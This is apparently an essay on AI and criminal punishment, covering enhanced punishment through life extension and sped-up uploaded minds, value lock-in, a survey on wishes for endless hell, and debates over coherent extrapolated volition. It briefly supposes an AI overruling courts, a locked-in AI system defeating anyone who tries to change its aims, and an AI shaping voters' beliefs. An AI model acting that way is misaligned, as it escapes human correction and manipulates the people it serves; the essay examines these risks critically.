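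This is a serious objection to an AI that obeys whoever is in office, but human oversight doesn't have to work that way. The people who oversee an AI could have the power to stop it from making arrests but not to make it lie to a dead prisoner's daughter. Rules adopted in advance could require the AI to keep copies of the evidence outside the government's reach, give families their relatives' files, and answer requests from international courts. The general's friends then couldn't hide what he did, even if they refused to try him.

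If the AI wrongly overruled every court, that mistake would also be harder to correct than a court's mistake in letting the general go home. Another court can reopen his case as long as he is alive and the evidence survives, but nobody may be in a position to overrule the AI. Because the general is old and no longer dangerous, the risk of waiting seems worth taking.

Waiting would be far worse if the killers were still in power and still killing. But the AI could stop the next massacre without deciding what anyone deserved for the last one, so even this case is a better argument for having the AI protect people than for letting it pass sentence. Stopping the killing would not put the general in jail, so the relatives who want him there would still have to persuade a human court, and they might lose.

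## How punishment could become extreme or permanent

Suppose the relatives win and a court sends the general to prison for life. He is 80, so his death will probably end the sentence within fifteen years. Death has always limited how long a person can be punished. Rulers die too, and the terror in the Soviet Union and China eased after Stalin and Mao died. A powerful AI might remove these limits, so a mistaken or excessive punishment could go on for centuries.

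### Longer lives and faster minds

In 2013 an English court gave life sentences to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whom they had starved, beaten and killed. They would serve at least thirty years. The philosopher Rebecca Roache, in *Enhanced punishment* (2013), called this "almost laughably inadequate" and described technologies that could make such a sentence harsher:

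- Medicine that stopped ageing could keep a prisoner alive to serve several hundred years.
- If engineers could copy a mind onto a computer and run it a million times faster, the prisoner would experience 1,000 years in under nine hours.
- Drugs or the design of a prison could make time seem to pass more slowly.
- Robot guards would remove a practical limit on harshness, because human guards need prisoners to be calm enough to manage safely.

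Newspapers presented this as a proposal. Roache replied that she did not advocate these methods. In *The future of punishment*, she explained that she and two colleagues were studying the ethical problems such technology might raise. She also doubted that anyone could ever be sure enough that an uploaded mind was the same person as the prisoner.

If the general owed fifteen years for each of his 300 victims, his sentence would come to 4,500 years. Today he would die in prison before completing it. If a computer ran his mind a million times faster than his brain does, he could serve the whole sentence in about 39 hours.

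Speed would also make mistakes much harder to correct. A court that realised its error after one hour would already have put the prisoner through 114 years of punishment. During a six-month appeal, he would experience 500,000 years. Even without faster minds, longer sentences make the moral doubts that Kolber described more serious. If there is one chance in twenty that a man does not deserve his punishment, the expected amount of undeserved punishment is one year for a 20-year sentence and fifty years for a 1,000-year sentence.

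*Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* (Davies, 2014) argues that using a drug to make a prison sentence feel longer would amount to torture. The drug would speed up the prisoner's thoughts but nothing around him, so he would be alone with his thoughts until it wore off. Davies also takes up a point from David Wallace, one of Roache's readers. Britain could use whips, racks and starvation diets, but it refuses to, even on people who tortured a child. It has therefore already decided that a punishment need not hurt as much as the crime did.

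Sentences could become harsher without anyone intending it. Some courts hand down terms of several hundred years, knowing that the prisoner will die long before the end. Anders Sandberg, one of Roache's colleagues, pointed out that if medicine extended everybody's life, those prisoners might have to serve the whole term. Refusing them the treatment might be like refusing them medical care, although *Lifespan Enhancement and Punishment* suggests that criminals may have forfeited any right to it. Unless the general's sentence were a fixed number of years, an AI that offered everyone another 200 years of life would have to either let him die of a condition it could cure or make his life sentence last two centuries.

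People who discuss 1,000-year sentences usually have someone like Hitler in mind. But Gizmodo notes that most prisoners are nothing like him, and that American courts already punish people of colour more harshly than white people for the same crimes. If a biased court adds a tenth to a prisoner's sentence, he loses two more years on a 20-year sentence and a hundred more on a 1,000-year one.

### A penal code that nobody can repeal

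Around 1800, English courts could hang people for some 200 offences, including picking a pocket. Juries often saved thieves from hanging by deliberately undervaluing the stolen goods. Parliament repealed most of these laws over the following decades. The law became milder because people could refuse to apply it, and because a new generation of politicians disagreed with the old one.

An AI might prevent both kinds of change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could keep an institution's aims fixed for millions of years. Its founders could store a detailed digital description of their aims, with enough copies to correct any error. AI systems would carry out those aims, and the institution could check these systems against the stored description and replace any that had drifted from it. If a new case were unclear, the institution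 could consult an AI that reasoned as the founders did. It would also need enough power to defeat anyone who tried to change it.

Under such a system, jurors could not undervalue stolen goods to spare a thief a harsher sentence, and the founders would in effect control punishment indefinitely. That would be welcome if they had written a good penal code, but hardly anyone today would want to live under the criminal law of 1800, and people in 2200 may think as badly of ours.

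### How many people want a hell

An AI with good aims would not invent endless punishment by itself, but it might serve people who wanted it. David Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries. They kept the answers of 1,084, after removing people who failed attention checks, gave contradictory percentages or admitted that they had not answered honestly. They called a person's answers "consistent and concerning" if they met three conditions:

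1. The person agreed with a statement in favour of endless punishment, scoring it at least 5 out of 7. One such statement was that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people".
2. The person chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain.
3. The person said that at least 1% of the world's people deserve such pain forever.

The survey included three such statements, and the share of people who met all three conditions varied slightly depending on which statement they agreed with.

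| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there is no hell, we should create one | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain for those who deserve it | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Althaus and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results. The questions were abstract and hypothetical, and people who rush through a paid survey may answer simply to express their dislike of evil. Online samples do not represent whole countries. In one American sample, 39% were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in another, which was closer to the national figure. The questions may also have meant slightly different things in different languages, despite professional translation. In Pakistan, only 13% of respondents passed the checks. Of those, 51% wanted to create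 hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions.

So the survey shows that many people like the idea of endless punishment, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do to a particular person. Residents of Mosul, for example, were more lenient towards individual collaborators than Iraq's courts were. According to Althaus and colleagues, no serious theologian has called for people to build a hell, and most believers would probably find the thought blasphemous. But the researchers also point out that a powerful AI could make carrying out a wish as quick as answering a survey. Someone who would never torture a prisoner by hand might agree to have a machine do it out of sight.

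### Would the wish survive reflection?

People often regret what they wanted when they were angry. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed. If a dead prisoner's daughter demanded that the general suffer forever, the AI would work out what she would want once she knew everything about the killings and had lived with that knowledge for many years.

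Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, applied the idea to a dictator in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). He argued that rulers commit many of their cruel acts to stay in power, by crushing rivals and paying off allies, and would have no reason to continue once their position was safe. He added that dictators also have friends and people they love, and that most would probably want a world full of happy people. A ruler might still torture his old enemies forever, which Habryka admits would be terrible, but the number of those enemies is limited. To outweigh the good in that world, the ruler would have to create enormous numbers of new people to torture, and Habryka thinks very few rulers would want that after long thought. He put the chance that Putin actively enjoys torture at about 3%.

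Habryka's critics doubted that reflection would do so much. Thane Ruthenis argued that some people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake. A religious zealot might also see hell as part of a just world, and still want it after learning that God did not exist. Another commenter said that a man who hates Bob may foresee that calm thought would make him pity Bob, and so tell the AI to leave his hatred unchanged while it improves the rest of his mind. Others thought that a dictator might never reflect. Habryka accepted that his argument did not cover a ruler who used the AI to act on first impulses.

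Althaus and colleagues add that many fanatics wish to be more devout, not more open-minded. An AI that faithfully extrapolated a fanatic's wishes might therefore make him more fanatical. It might even spare him the pain of learning that his life's work had been a series of atrocities.

One commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply to Habryka, guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and that the figure might be 10% among those who rise to great power. Neither number is based on good data. The same commenter thought it would be foolish for anyone to make their present values permanent, but another could imagine religious people doing so to make sure they never lost their faith.

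Habryka is probably right about cruelty that depends on false beliefs. A Nazi who understood that Jews had done him no harm would lose his main reason for hating them. But the wish to punish the general does not depend on a factual mistake, because he did have 300 people killed. Moore has thought about punishment for decades without giving up retributivism. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who rejects free will, opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of keeping Hitler alive in endless agony, and insists that he would never want to act on it. Reflection stopped him from endorsing the wish but did not remove it. Reflection seems more likely to save people who have done nothing wrong than to settle how long the guilty should suffer.

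Combining everyone's reflected wishes would dilute the cruelty of any one person, but it could also give cruel people too much influence. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* criticises a plan in which representatives of everybody's wishes bargain with one another. If they fail to agree, one person chosen at random decides everything. Suppose that a good future is worth 1 to most people, an empty one 0 and life in hell −100, and that one person in a hundred wants hell for everyone else. The random choice is then worth

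0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to everybody else. They would accept even an empty future to avoid it, so the one person in a hundred can demand almost anything. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that the trouble lies in the whole idea of an AI that does what a group wants.

One fix would be to count a wish about another person only if it shows concern for that person's welfare, or if that person would approve of counting it. This is close to Harsanyi's proposal to exclude malicious preferences. The rule would stop anyone from bargaining with the threat of hell, but it would also discard the daughter's wish to see the general in prison, so retributivists would reject it.

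### Does proportionality rule out endless punishment?

Retributivists can fairly say that their view doesn't justify eternal punishment, because a punishment in proportion to a finite wrong must be finite. However many murders the general committed, at some point he would have suffered enough.

This rules out endless punishment but not very long punishment, so it would allow his 4,500 years. Punishments for small wrongs can also add up. If an AI decided that eating a factory-farmed chicken deserved one month in prison, someone who ate twenty a year for sixty years would face a century in prison, and the AI would consider that proportionate.

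The argument also fails if a court measures a sentence by how much of a person's life it takes. By that measure, ten years takes a quarter of the remaining life of someone who will live another forty, and the equivalent sentence for someone who will live forever would never end. Two legal scholars quoted by Gizmodo wrote that even a 1,000-year term would be "inconsequential in the context of an immortal life". The article's objection is that nobody can know how long such a life will last, since even a person who never aged might die in an accident. A retributivist who wants to exclude endless punishment therefore has to measure a sentence by the suffering it causes, not by the share of a life it takes.

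Some people think a wrong can be infinite. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards argued that because God is infinitely great, a sin against God is infinitely bad and deserves endless punishment. A secular version would be that each human life has infinite worth, which makes every murder an infinite wrong. But then the proportionate punishment for killing one person would be the same as for killing 300. The murderer's life would also have infinite worth, so it is unclear why the AI could treat his suffering as a small matter.

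A wrong can also be ongoing. Each day that the general hides a grave, he wrongs the family again, and a court might detain him until he says where it is. That detention has no fixed end, but he can end it by telling the truth. It becomes much more dangerous if he has forgotten where the grave is and nobody believes him, because he then has no way to end it.

Proportionality is hardest to defend when a wrong has an enormous number of victims. Someone who used an AI to enslave every future generation might harm trillions of people. Adding up the punishment he deserved for harming each of them would give a sentence longer than the present age of the universe. Anyone who finds that monstrous must think there is a limit to what may be done to a person, whatever he did. Kant accepted one such limit when he forbade torturing even murderers.

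### Limits to set in advance

Althaus and colleagues think that any founding charter for a world with superintelligent AI should forbid people to inflict extreme suffering on any sentient being against its will. Such a cap would be easier to apply than proportionality, because a judge would not have to decide how bad the crime was. The cap would have to count time as the prisoner experiences it, or a government could evade it by speeding up the prisoner's mind. It should also have no exception for the worst offenders, since fanatics tend to put all their enemies in that category. In some movements, members prove their loyalty by demanding ever harsher measures, and anyone who proposes only execution may look like a traitor.

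A cap on punishment might let some mass murderers suffer less than they deserve, but most retributivists think that is less bad than punishing too much. Like any maximum penalty, it would also do little to deter leaders from killing again once their crimes already warranted the maximum.

Another safeguard is to use only punishments that a court can reverse. A court can return a fine, but it cannot undo an execution or a change to someone's character. Prison falls in between, and life extension might make it easier to reverse. An innocent man who had lost ten years could receive ten more, though he would still have missed his children growing up. Without such medicine, even five years in prison could be irreversible for the general at 80, so a strict rule would keep him out of prison. A looser rule would allow prison as long as he could leave when an appeal succeeded, and would forbid running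 any prisoner's mind faster than the court that might free him.

Lock-in would be less likely if penal rules lapsed every twenty years unless people voted to renew them. If each vote had a 10% chance of ending a bad rule, the rule would have a 35% chance of lasting 200 years and about a 0.5% chance of lasting 1,000. Lapsing by default matters because a government could otherwise keep a rule by never holding the vote. But the votes would achieve little if the AI shaped what voters believed, or had taught several generations that the rule was obviously right.

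The bar on creating minds to punish them has the clearest case of the four. Jakobus Onnen, the gunman in the 1941 photograph, died in 1943. An AI might build a mind from his letters, photographs and family history and make it suffer for what he did. Most of his letters are gone, so the result would be largely guesswork. Even a perfect copy might be a new person who had never shot anyone. Someone who thinks a perfect copy would be Onnen could call its punishment just, but would have to be very sure of a disputed theory of personal identity. The bar would also block the worst outcome in Habryka's debate, in which a cruel ruler tortures trillions of minds, because the ruler would have to create them first.

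The ban would need careful wording. A ban that covered only minds created for punishment would let a government create minds for research and punish them afterwards. But if it protected every uploaded mind, the general could escape prison by moving onto a computer. A court could still publish its findings about his uploaded mind, take his property and keep him away from his victims' families, none of which requires making anyone suffer.

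A permanent ban on extreme punishment would itself be a form of lock-in. But if later generations decided the ban had been too lenient, they could still punish offenders who were alive, whereas nobody could undo a thousand years of pain. People could also leave the ban open to change through a slow and difficult procedure. A fanatic who controlled the AI from the start would leave these limits out, so they would do more to restrain a decent government or AI that had become too sure of what the guilty deserve.
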